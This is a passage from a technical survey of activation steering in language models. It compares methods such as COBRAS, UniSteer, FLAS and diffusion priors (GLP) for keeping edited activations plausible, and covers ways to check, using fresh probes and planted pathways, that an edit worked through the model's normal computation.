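| No steering | 29.1 / 0.255 | 36.9 / 0.207 | 43.0 / 0.218 | 64.8 / 0.194 |
| Difference in means | 37.9 / 0.076 | 63.2 / 0.167 | 61.0 / 0.152 | 67.7 / 0.119 |
| Linear-AcT | 40.0 / 0.240 | 42.7 / 0.189 | 51.0 / 0.199 | 67.0 / 0.181 |
| COBRAS | 40.3 / 0.138 | 66.4 / 0.096 | 68.1 / 0.107 | 69.7 / 0.114 |

Adding the difference in means beat Linear-AcT in seven of the eight comparisons, even though it ignores differences in spread. But it damaged the text more, with a perplexity of 75.6 on Falcon-7B against 16.1 for Linear-AcT. Incoherent text is rarely toxic, which may explain part of its advantage. Matching each coordinate's distribution therefore seems to protect fluency more than it strengthens the intended effect.

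On Llama, COBRAS raised truthfulness from 45.1% to 82.8%, but the share of informative answers fell from 97.6% to 84.9%. COBRAS preserves other abilities in large part because of its gate, which is not specific to the bridge. When Dalili and colleagues added a simpler gate to four methods, including the difference in means, accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge stayed close to that of the unsteered model. With that gate, COBRAS scored 63.6 on TruthfulQA and its closest competitor 61.7, so its lead shrank from 4.6 points to 1.9.

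### Velocity fields from noise to activations

Flow matching trains a continuous flow without computing likelihoods. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, applied it to language model activations paired with descriptions such as "Be helpful". For an activation a₁, training draws Gaussian noise a₀ and a time t between 0 and 1, and forms the mixture

a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁.

A network learns to predict the velocity a₁ − a₀ from the mixture, the time and the description. Following the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into an activation that fits the description. Flow matching can also train a general prior without descriptions, as in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*.

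To edit an activation, UniSteer follows the flow backwards from t = 1 to t = 1 − λ under a description of the current behaviour, then forwards again under a description of the desired one. At λ = 1, this is StyleFlow's procedure. Smaller values of λ preserve more of the original activation but can leave the result between the two distributions. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 under both descriptions, with a mean of −5 under the first and 5 under the second. For an ideal flow, an edit with λ = 0.5 moves −5 to about −2.1, which is 2.9 standard deviations from the first mean and 7.1 from the second.

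The velocity field implies a density, which the trace formula could in principle recover, but Shi and colleagues report no likelihoods. They use the flow to classify text as toxic or not by running an activation part of the way back and then forward again under each label, and choosing the label that reconstructs it best. This reached 85% accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, but the reconstruction error does not measure density. Exact integration would return the original activation under every label, so the differences in error between labels come from integrating in finite steps.

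Each cell in the table gives UniSteer's steering result, followed by the best result among four competing methods. The persona test measures traits such as sycophancy. The last column gives the percentage of constraints met when a prompt contains ten.

| Model | Persona | TruthfulQA | Fine-grained concepts | Ten constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.03 / 67.33 | 68.01 / 72.50 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 6.83 / 5.82 |
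| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.67 / 54.67 | 71.37 / 73.90 | 0.74 / 0.56 | 6.63 / 5.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.75 / 80.67 | 90.80 / 87.71 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 13.05 / 11.45 |

One UniSteer model handles every description, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted the other methods separately for each behaviour. That makes UniSteer's results more impressive, although they are mixed on the smaller models. The persona scores leave out answers below a coherence threshold, so they do not show how often steering made the text incoherent. The paper does not test long answers, multi-turn conversations or complex reasoning.

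### A path without a density

Flow-based activation steering, or FLAS, has a velocity field too, but its path starts from the unsteered activation instead of noise. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train the field v on the text that the model should write. Given a description c of the concept, the edit takes N steps,

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N)·v(h_k, kT/N, c),

where T is the total flow time and sets the strength. The last state goes to the next layer, and training raises the probability of text that expresses the concept. The language model itself stays frozen. This reverses the fine-tuning of Laguna and colleagues, in which the edit is fixed and the later layers adapt to it.

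FLAS doesn't model a density, because neither end of the path has a known distribution and the loss doesn't compare edited activations with ordinary ones. The loss therefore doesn't penalize an unusual activation if it leads to the right text.

FLAS nonetheless performs strongly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering concepts. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For concepts that were not in the training data, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B-IT, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.762. On the 9B model the scores were 1.113 and 1.091, too close to show a clear advantage. FLAS needed many training concepts to beat prompting on the 2B model, overtaking it somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

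With a single step, the score on the smaller model fell to 0.837, and more than three steps brought no clear gain. The path bends, since its early steps point in quite different directions from its later ones. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence about the geometry of activation space. It is weaker evidence than the weekday experiments provide, because the later layers receive only the end of the path. Jin and colleagues also did not measure whether the intermediate or final states lie near ordinary activations.

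### Exact likelihoods in large language models

Little evidence shows that likelihood-based flows can correct edits in large language models. The image experiments used activations with 64 to 2,048 dimensions and did not involve generating text. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) combines a language model with an exact-likelihood flow, but for a different purpose. The flow models "continuous thoughts", vectors that replace written reasoning steps, and makes them easy to sample and score. These vectors come from an encoder that compresses text, so the results do not show how well a flow would fit the ordinary activations of an existing model.

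Such a fit may be difficult if the activations lie very close to a thin manifold. Suppose the noise around the curve x₂ = x₁² had a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.5. The flow would have to divide x₂ − x₁² by 0.001 to give the second coordinate of the code a variance of 1. An error of 0.01 in the fitted curve would then shift the code by 10 standard deviations, and ordinary activations would have extremely low density under the flow.

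An edit can have a high likelihood and still be untypical. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, and a Gaussian code of that size usually lies about √4,096 = 64 from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but practically no ordinary activation has a code near it. A correction that maximised the code's density would therefore move every edit to the centre and erase the differences between inputs. A safer test is whether the edited activation's likelihood falls within the range found for held-out ordinary activations. Measuring this for edits of increasing size, along with the quality of the resulting text, would also test Xu and colleagues' assumption that damage grows with distance from the manifold.

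## Correcting edits with a diffusion model of activations

Correcting an edit requires only the direction in which an implausible activation should move, not exact likelihoods. A diffusion model can learn this direction from activations with noise added. A denoising autoencoder works on the same principle, but a diffusion model covers every noise level up to pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

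Luo and colleagues built the main example, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained versions of it on one billion activations each, for Llama language models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### Training on noisy activations

The GLP trains by flow matching, as UniSteer does, but with time running the other way. Each step mixes a standardised activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

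z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.

Here t = 0 is the clean activation and t = 1 is pure noise. A network û learns to predict the velocity ε − z₀ by minimising

‖û(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖².

Suppose one coordinate is 2 in the activation and −1 in the noise. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3, so moving back by half a unit of time gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, the clean value. In practice, many pairs of activation and noise could have produced the same mixture, and the best prediction is their average velocity. That average changes along the way, so the model removes noise in small steps from t to an earlier time t′:

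z_t′ = z_t + (t′ − t)·û(z_t, t).

The network is a stack of feedforward blocks and processes one token's activation at a time. It receives no concept description and no information about the rest of the text. The training activations come from the middle layer of each language model as it processes web pages, and they need no labels. Language models suit this method because they produce an activation for every token, whereas a bird classifier produces one per photograph, and CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs.

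### The correction procedure

To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues adapted SDEdit, a method for making edited images realistic:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Standardise the result, using each coordinate's mean and standard deviation among ordinary activations.
3. Mix it with fresh noise: (1 − t_start) × edited activation + t_start × ε, with t_start = 0.5.
4. Remove the noise with the GLP in 20 steps, from t = 0.5 to t = 0.
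5. Restore the original scale and pass the activation to the next layer.

The correction depends on the random noise in step 3. The noise hides part of the edited activation, and the network fills in what ordinarily goes with the rest. Shi and colleagues don't need this noise because they change the text description between the backward and forward runs, but the GLP has no description to change.

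### How much of an edit survives

The trade-off is easiest to see when the activation is a single number with a standard normal distribution and the denoiser is exact. After step 3, ordinary activations have variance (1 − t)² + t², where t is t_start. The exact flow simply rescales them to variance 1, so an edited value x becomes

[(1 − t)x + tε] / √((1 − t)² + t²).

The table gives the average result and its standard deviation.

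| t_start | Edited value of 6 becomes | Edited value of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.8 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 ± 0.7 | 0.7 ± 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 ± 1.0 | 0.2 ± 1.0 |

A value of 6 is extremely implausible, and it remains so after correction at t_start = 0.5. Correction also weakens edits that didn't need it. A value of 1 was already harmless, but it loses the same 29% on average and varies so much after correction that it comes out negative about one time in six. The user can offset the average loss by setting the value to 1.4, but the variation remains.

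Taking many small steps also matters. A single step from t = 0.5 would turn 6 into 3 instead of 4.2, because it returns the average of all the clean activations that could have produced the noisy one. It would also shrink the spread of ordinary activations to 71% of its usual value.

With several coordinates, the correction shrinks an edit more in some directions than in others. At t_start = 0.5, it keeps a share √(λ/(1 + λ)) of the edit along a direction in which ordinary activations have variance λ. In the wings and belly example, the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both features become paler and 0.1 perpendicular to it, so the correction keeps 81% of the edit in the first direction and 30% in the second. On average, it moves the implausible bird at (1, −1) to (0.3, −0.3) and the plausible one at (1, 0.8) to (0.76, 0.70), so much more of the change to white wings survives when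 the edit has already changed the belly to match.

Real steering vectors are far larger than these edits. A standardised activation with 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 64. If the steering vector is equally long, it still contributes 32 after step 3, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.5, far too small to hide the edit. The network then receives an input unlike those in its training, and its output may not be plausible, so evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

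### Fit to ordinary activations

Luo and colleagues first checked whether the GLP generates realistic activations. They compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using Fréchet distance, which is 0 when two sets have the same mean and covariance. As a baseline, they used a sparse autoencoder, which had the easier task of reconstructing real activations.

| Activations compared with real ones | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
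|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | – |
| GLP, 3.3 or 3.4 billion parameters | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

On Llama 8B, the GLP is closer to the sparse autoencoder than to real data. The test compares only the mean and covariance, so a Gaussian that matched both would pass it. The distances therefore do not show that the GLP has learned a curved manifold. They come from samples generated with 1,000 denoising steps, although in a plot of the first two principal components, samples already looked like real activations after about 20 steps.

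A second test is closer to how people would use the prior. Luo and colleagues noised and denoised unedited activations at every token of 2,048 passages, then measured how much worse Llama 8B predicted the text. Its loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, perplexity rose by about 5% with the diffusion model and 22% with the autoencoder.

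This increase is small given how much the procedure blurs a standard normal value in the table. A likely reason is that the coordinates of real activations are strongly correlated. A direction with a variance of 100 keeps 99.5% of its value at t_start = 0.5, so the procedure preserves almost all the information in such directions.

The training loss falls predictably with compute. If C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, the loss of the Llama 1B priors follows

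L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1·C^(−0.169).

A network that always predicted zero would have a loss of 2. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians, the best possible network would reach π/2 ≈ 1.57. The largest Llama 1B prior took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.76. The GLP therefore clearly exploits some structure in the activations. Halving the gap between 0.76 and 0.52 would take 60 times as much compute. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 GPU, so a run 60 times as long would take about 11 months.

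None of these figures measures how much the GLP improves on a Gaussian prior that includes correlations. The exact denoiser for such a Gaussian has a simple formula, so running the same correction with it would be an easy and informative comparison.

### Concept strength against fluency

A correction that merely weakened every edit would make the text more fluent and the concept fainter, and the user could get the same result with a smaller steering vector. Luo and colleagues therefore varied the steering strength with and without correction, and compared how much concept each method achieved at a given level of fluency. They did this in three settings:

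- **Sparse autoencoder features.** They steered Llama 8B along 500 randomly chosen feature directions, with five instructions per feature and ten strengths. A language model rated the concept and the fluency of each answer from 0 to 2.
- **Personas.** They steered the instruction-tuned Llama 8B towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. The model gave ten answers to each of 20 questions per trait, and a language model rated them from 0 to 100.
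- **Sentiment.** They steered both models towards positive text with the difference in average activations between two sets of examples. Llama 1B completed 100 neutral openings with up to 20 tokens each, again with a language model as judge.

Correction improved the trade-off in all three. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature may fail because the feature's description, which comes from the texts that activate it, does not match its steering direction, which comes from the decoder. Correction cannot fix that mismatch, so its success suggests that implausible activations cause some of the failures.

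The sentiment experiment also compared priors of different sizes. When steering Llama 1B, priors trained with more compute improved both concept and fluency scores, and the gains tracked the training loss. Luo and colleagues averaged these results over steering vectors at least as long as a typical activation, because correction helped most there. Correction helps less when a much smaller vector is enough to produce the desired effect.

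In the printed persona examples, the GLP correction allowed a steering strength of 3.0, compared with 2.0 for the plain edit, at the same fluency score. That score was only 34 out of 100, so both edits still damaged fluency considerably.

A larger sentiment test did not use a language model judge. It covered 1,000 openings, with a sentiment classifier to measure the concept and the probability Llama 8B assigned to the text to measure fluency. Correction again improved the trade-off between the two, for both positive and negative sentiment. This fluency measure tends to favour repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Plain steering repeats the same sentence in one printed example, so the measure may understate the benefit of correction.

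### What correction does to the concept

*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) tested more directly whether correction preserves an edit. They trained a GLP for ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids, and steered three properties determined by the string alone: hydrophobicity (how strongly the protein repels water), electric charge and an instability index.

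Their procedure rewrites a protein in 30 rounds. Each round masks a random tenth of the amino acids, adds a steering vector to the activations at those positions without changing their norms, and lets the model fill in new amino acids. In half of the experiments, a GLP first corrects the steered activations, with t_start = 0.7.

At each strength, they steered 40 proteins up and 40 down, then subtracted one average change from the other. This cancels any shift that is the same in both directions. The table gives this difference for each property, measured in standard deviations of that property among ordinary proteins. The weak edit adds a vector 13% as long as a typical activation, and the strong edit adds one 64% as long.

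| Property | Weak edit, plain | Weak edit, corrected | Strong edit, plain | Strong edit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Charge | 0.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Instability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Correction made these edits stronger, whereas in the Gaussian example it could only weaken them. Perhaps the later layers respond little to a steering vector until the prior adds the features that usually accompany it. Masking may also explain the result. Hinjos and Urcelay collected training activations from ordinary protein sequences but applied the correction at masked positions. If the training data included no masked positions, the GLP may have turned these activations into ones typical of particular amino acids, making the model strongly favor a choice that the steering vector had made only slightly more likely. The experiments do not distinguish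 between the two explanations.

The correction also changed hydrophobicity without any steering. In uncorrected runs, 30 rounds of rewriting moved both hydrophobic and hydrophilic proteins towards the middle, whereas the correction made both groups more hydrophobic, by 1.8 standard deviations relative to the uncorrected runs. An exact denoiser would leave the distribution of ordinary activations unchanged, so the drift suggests that the prior is imperfect or that the inputs differ from its training data. An experimenter who steered only towards higher hydrophobicity would mistake some of this drift for a steering effect unless they also ran the correction with no edit.

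Results were less favourable when Hinjos and Urcelay fixed features of a sparse autoencoder to produce particular protein structures, using t_start = 0.5 for the correction. Here correction favoured helices, a common structure, over strands, a rare one. Even with no feature fixed, it raised the share of amino acids in helices from 54% to 77%. Strands almost never appeared without steering, and the strongest setting raised their share to 11% without correction but only 6% with it.

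Hinjos and Urcelay also measured plausibility by the GLP's own loss, which is higher for less plausible activations. Unedited activations scored 0.869 and the most strongly steered ones 1.743; those same steered activations scored 0.944 after one correction. These scores are not an independent check, because the GLP also made the correction. The gain did not persist in the finished proteins. When ESM-2 was run on the finished sequences, its activations were no more plausible than those for sequences from uncorrected steering. ESM-2 computes these activations afresh from the amino acids, so the correction can affect them only by changing which amino acids were chosen.

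### Denoisers that delete the edit

Smaller experiments show that a denoiser can easily fail. *Steering Denoiser*, a student project on GPT-2 small, trained a network to repair, in one pass, activations displaced along 256 directions from a sparse autoencoder. On six features outside that set, steering with the denoiser expressed the concept in 17.6% of cases, compared with 16.1% for plain steering, and reduced perplexity from 193 to 151. When trained on ordinary Gaussian noise instead, the same network did not beat plain steering at any level of perplexity.

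The approach did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B. The *Steering Denoiser* for that model was meant to repair steering towards an "evil" persona, and the evaluation used 40 answers per setting. The table gives the trait score followed by the coherence score, both out of 100.

| Method | Steering strength 0.5 | Steering strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain steering | 14.3 / 56.9 | 13.0 / 21.8 |
| Denoiser | 10.5 / 51.6 | 1.5 / 12.3 |
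| Denoiser, concept-preserving version | 11.9 / 35.9 | 0.0 / 1.3 |

At strength 1.0, the denoiser removed most of the trait and made the text less coherent. At strength 3, its output had a quarter of the original activation's norm. The project's explanation is that a one-step denoiser trained on squared error returns something close to the average activation when its input is far from its training data. This removes the edit along with much of the activation's information about the text.

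A second Gemma denoiser, trained on a fixed set of 256 directions as in GPT-2, had the opposite problem. It removed disturbances in those directions almost perfectly but left edits in new directions nearly unchanged. The 256 directions span a third of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space but only a ninth of Gemma's. Low training loss was therefore weak evidence that either denoiser was useful, and both had to be tested on unfamiliar directions.

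These networks had 12 and 95 million parameters and used a single denoising step, so their failures do not carry over directly to the GLP. But the failures show that a correction that works on one model may be harmful on another.

### Holding the edited direction fixed

If the prior changes everything except the edited direction, it cannot undo the edit. Let v be that direction, with length 1, and c the chosen value. A hard clamp sets the activation's component along v to c and leaves the rest alone:

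h′ = h + (c − v·h)v.

A constraint-preserving prior starts from h′ and removes the component along v from the noise and from each denoising step, so v·h′ stays at c.

In the bird example, with the wings held at 1 and an exact denoiser, the belly would go from −1 to 0.1 on average at t_start = 0.5, and to 0.7 at t_start = 0.8. Without the constraint, the stronger noise would reduce the wings to 0.1. With the direction fixed, more noise no longer removes more of the edit, but it still erases detail about this particular bird, such as a belly slightly darker than the wings predict.

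The prior released as *Constraint-Preserving Tangent Flow (16.5M) for GPT-2 small activations* was trained to remove noise that left one direction untouched, and it undid 77% of the damage such noise did to GPT-2's predictions. But applying it to hard-clamped activations made predictions slightly worse. *Learned activation priors for steering GPT-2 small*, from the same study, reports a loss increase of 0.006 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.011). The study also trained ordinary flow priors, a flow conditioned on the direction and its value, and a denoiser for steering-like disturbances. None of these beat the hard clamp once the edited component was held fixed.

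The edits left little to repair, however. The hard clamp raised the loss by only 0.003 to 0.054, and merely reconstructing unedited Llama activations with the GLP raises it by about 0.05. The priors were also small, with 16 to 60 million parameters. The result is good evidence against correcting mild edits, but it does not show what a constraint would do for a large GLP and a steering vector with the same norm as the activation, the setting where Luo and colleagues found the largest gains.

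It also suggests a control for experiments that let the denoiser change the component along the edited direction v. Any denoiser that shortens the edit will make the text more fluent. Measuring this component before and after correction would show how much of the improvement comes from shortening the edit and how much from changes elsewhere in the activation.

Other designs are less strict. *Steering Denoiser for GPT-2 Small* trains its denoiser to retain the steered feature while also accounting for the effect on the model's output. Hinjos and Urcelay propose editing during denoising, either by guiding each step towards the desired property or by setting one of the GLP's internal units to a chosen value.

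Some of those units track recognisable concepts. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with Llama 8B activations, the best single GLP unit reached an average AUROC of 0.87, against 0.76 for the best sparse autoencoder feature. But a unit that detects a concept well may not be useful for controlling it. In the protein experiments, the feature that best detected zinc fingers, a type of protein structure, never produced a complete one when Hinjos and Urcelay fixed its value.

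### Limits of the current prior

The GLP corrects the activation at each token separately. Steering usually changes many tokens, but the GLP adds independent noise to each and does not model how their activations fit together. Each corrected activation may therefore be ordinary by itself even though no text would produce the full sequence of activations.

The network also never receives the original activation. It has to infer what the text was about from a noisy version of the edited activation, so it may replace details that the edit did not change. Luo and colleagues suggest giving it the original activation as well. This should preserve more detail, but training would have to prevent the network from copying the original and discarding the edit.

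The main models each cover one layer. Luo and colleagues also trained one model on all 16 layers of Llama 1B. Its Fréchet distance in the middle layer was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a model trained on that layer alone, so one network can cover several layers with some loss of quality. An edit spread over several layers would still need a correction at each one, and each correction adds noise.

Correction also requires a lot of computation when the model runs. The prior for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times per token, which takes roughly eight times as much arithmetic as Llama 8B itself. The largest prior for Llama 1B has more parameters than Llama 1B does.

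Fine-tuned versions of a model may not all need a new prior. The persona results on the instruction-tuned Llama 8B used the GLP trained on the base model. But reconstructing the instruction-tuned model's unedited activations raised its loss by 0.086, compared with 0.051 for the base model. Some of what fine-tuning changed is evidently unlikely under the prior, so the correction may remove it along with the damage from the edit.

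## Checking that a realistic edit worked for the right reason

Suppose the birdwatcher corrects the wings and the network then names the right species. To know whether the edit worked as intended, the birdwatcher needs answers to four separate questions:

1. Did the network's representation of the concept change?
2. Is the edited activation plausible?
3. Did the output respond?
4. Did it respond through the computation that the network uses on ordinary inputs?

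An edit can succeed on some of these and fail on others. For example, the linear edits in Rayworld satisfied the probe but barely changed the predicted frame. An edit can also produce the right species by activating units that no ordinary photograph activates. Most experiments on this last problem use language models.

### Reading the concept again

The probe that guided an edit can't provide an independent check on it, because the edit was chosen to satisfy that probe. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, therefore trained fresh probes on separate data. They used them to measure two quantities from 0 to 1: completeness, which is how close the fresh probe's prediction comes to the requested value, and selectivity, which is how little the predictions for other concepts change.

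They tested BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The edit changed whether the model represented the subject, "boy", as singular or plural, and was supposed to leave the number of the other noun, "keys", the same. They trained the fresh probes on sentences selected so that the two nouns' numbers were independent, because otherwise a probe for one noun could partly rely on the other. A fresh probe for white wings would have the same problem if white wings always came with pale bellies.

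The table gives results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting.

| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Gradient search with a nonlinear probe, three methods | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |
| Linear, removes the concept, two methods | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 |

The gradient searches, which resemble Laguna and colleagues' recipe, changed the other noun's number most. But in the first nine layers, they had the best balance of completeness and selectivity.

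Fresh probes also learn only from ordinary activations, so they can be inaccurate on very unusual edits. Canby and colleagues suggest this as one reason why edits that remove a concept have low completeness, since no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number.

### How far common interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues measured how three interventions change the distribution of a language model's activations. One adds the difference between two average activations. Another replaces each activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), runs the model on two inputs and copies part of one activation into the other. DAS learns which part to copy by training for the output that the copied concept value should produce.

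Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set have to move to match another set. They compared edited activations with natural ones, and used the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. All three interventions produced distances above the baseline. For the sparse autoencoder, the excess came entirely from reconstruction error.

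### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An activation's distance from ordinary activations does not show whether the difference matters. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it does not change the later layers' output. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, then adding a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. A divergence can also be harmless if the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate. Replacing 3 with 0.5 then leaves the output the same, even if the resulting combination of values never occurs naturally.

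A divergence is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues' small network has three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the units and predicts class A if the total is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the edit adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

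| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the prediction to class A, but the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0) does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation.

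Projecting that edited activation onto the line between the two class-A activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the total drops to 0. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the edit worked only because it left the natural distribution. But the same projection also undoes the edit to (0, 0, 1, 1), which worked through unit 1, as a natural class-A activation does. The projected point is the class-A average, which the network does not classify as A, so a failure after projection is weak evidence about how the edit worked.

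Some pernicious changes affect the prediction only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the prediction also depends on a context value and can be a third class, C. With natural activations, the network predicts C only when the context value exceeds 1.25, but after the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0), it predicts C whenever the value exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only context values of 0.75 or below would miss this change.

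Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect the output may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

### Pulling edits towards natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to DAS training. For an edited activation ĥ, the loss is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*),

where h* is the average of natural activations that have the concept values the edit should produce. The language model stays frozen, and the loss affects only which part of the activation DAS learns to copy.

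In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this loss a small weight brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less successful. The dataset had few examples with exactly the right concept values, so the researchers had to generate a matching text for each intervention.

They also tried a version that applies the loss only to the copied part and ignores the model's output. On artificial data with ten classes, its earth mover's distance along the two relevant features was 0.007, against 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Its edits produced the intended class 99.9% of the time, against 99.7% for ordinary DAS. It also transferred better between closely spaced and widely spaced classes. Across 30 training runs, a larger earth mover's distance was correlated with worse transfer (R² = 0.73), but the runs used different losses, which may explain part of the correlation.

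This approach can fail in the small network. If h* is the average of the two class-A activations, an edit that reaches h* exactly does not produce class A. Grant and colleagues also caution that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that an edit avoids unused pathways.

### Planting pathways to get ground truth

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits relied on an unusual pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding such pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, across 928 configurations. The models did two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

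Each planted unit computes

max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs 0 on all of these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. An edit that pushes u·x above b activates the unit, which can then tip the answer.

Liu and Chen computed the answer to every intervention both with the planted units on and with them off. They counted an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the intended answer only with the units on.

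They planted four kinds of pathway. The first consists of new units that are normally silent. The second drives a single existing neuron, and the third spreads the drive over 64 neurons. The fourth, which is the hardest to detect, spreads it over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

### Why distance fails and a downstream test does better

On the pronoun task, wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Distance from an edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour therefore detected them with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change.

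Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers:

1. For each later neuron, record the range of its values on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the edited model again, forcing each later neuron to stay within its range.
3. Compute max(0, m − m_c)/m_typical.

Here m is the margin by which the edited model prefers its answer, m_c is that margin with the neurons restricted, and m_typical is the median margin on natural prompts. If the restriction reduces the margin from 4 to 1 and a typical margin is 2, the result is 1.5. The calculation requires natural prompts but no examples of edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

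The table compares AUROCs for separating wrong-mechanism successes from other successes. Each cell gives the range across models and tasks, and the ranges in the middle column also cover the three kinds of out-of-range pathway.

| Test | Pathways with neurons out of range | Pathways with every neuron in range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural neighbour at the edited layer | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
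| Mahalanobis distance at the edited layer | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Distance from natural activations in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution with local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the middle column result partly from the design. Restricting a normally silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is nearly the same method Liu and Chen used to determine the ground truth, so they treat these pathways as a sanity check.

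Restricting neurons one at a time has little effect when every neuron is already in range. In the wings and belly example, it would leave the implausible bird at (1, −1) unchanged, because pale wings and dark bellies are each common. The version with local projection first moves each later layer's activation onto a flat approximation of its 30 nearest natural neighbours. This raised the scores for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task. On the pronoun task, Qwen and GPT-2 scored only 0.48 and 0.57, so no test yet detects in-range pathways reliably.

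### Penalising unusual activity in later layers

Training can steer edits toward these pathways. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted out-of-range pathways. In 81% to 100% of the successful edits, the planted units supplied more than half of the margin. DAS training rewards only the intended answer, so it uses the planted pathway when that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

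An experiment on GPT-2 added a penalty for later-layer activations that lie far from the principal subspace of natural activations with the intended answer. With this penalty, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted units fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate dropped only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

The penalty worked much less well when DAS could not use the directions that normally carry the pronoun information. The penalty made successful edits rarer, but 92% to 100% of the edits that did succeed still relied mainly on planted units.

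### How often this happens in unmodified models

In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen counted the successful edits with a Hidden-Pathway Contribution above 1. For the standard interventions, these were at most 0.8% of successful edits in every model and task. Even when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main principal component in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successful edits had a contribution above 1.

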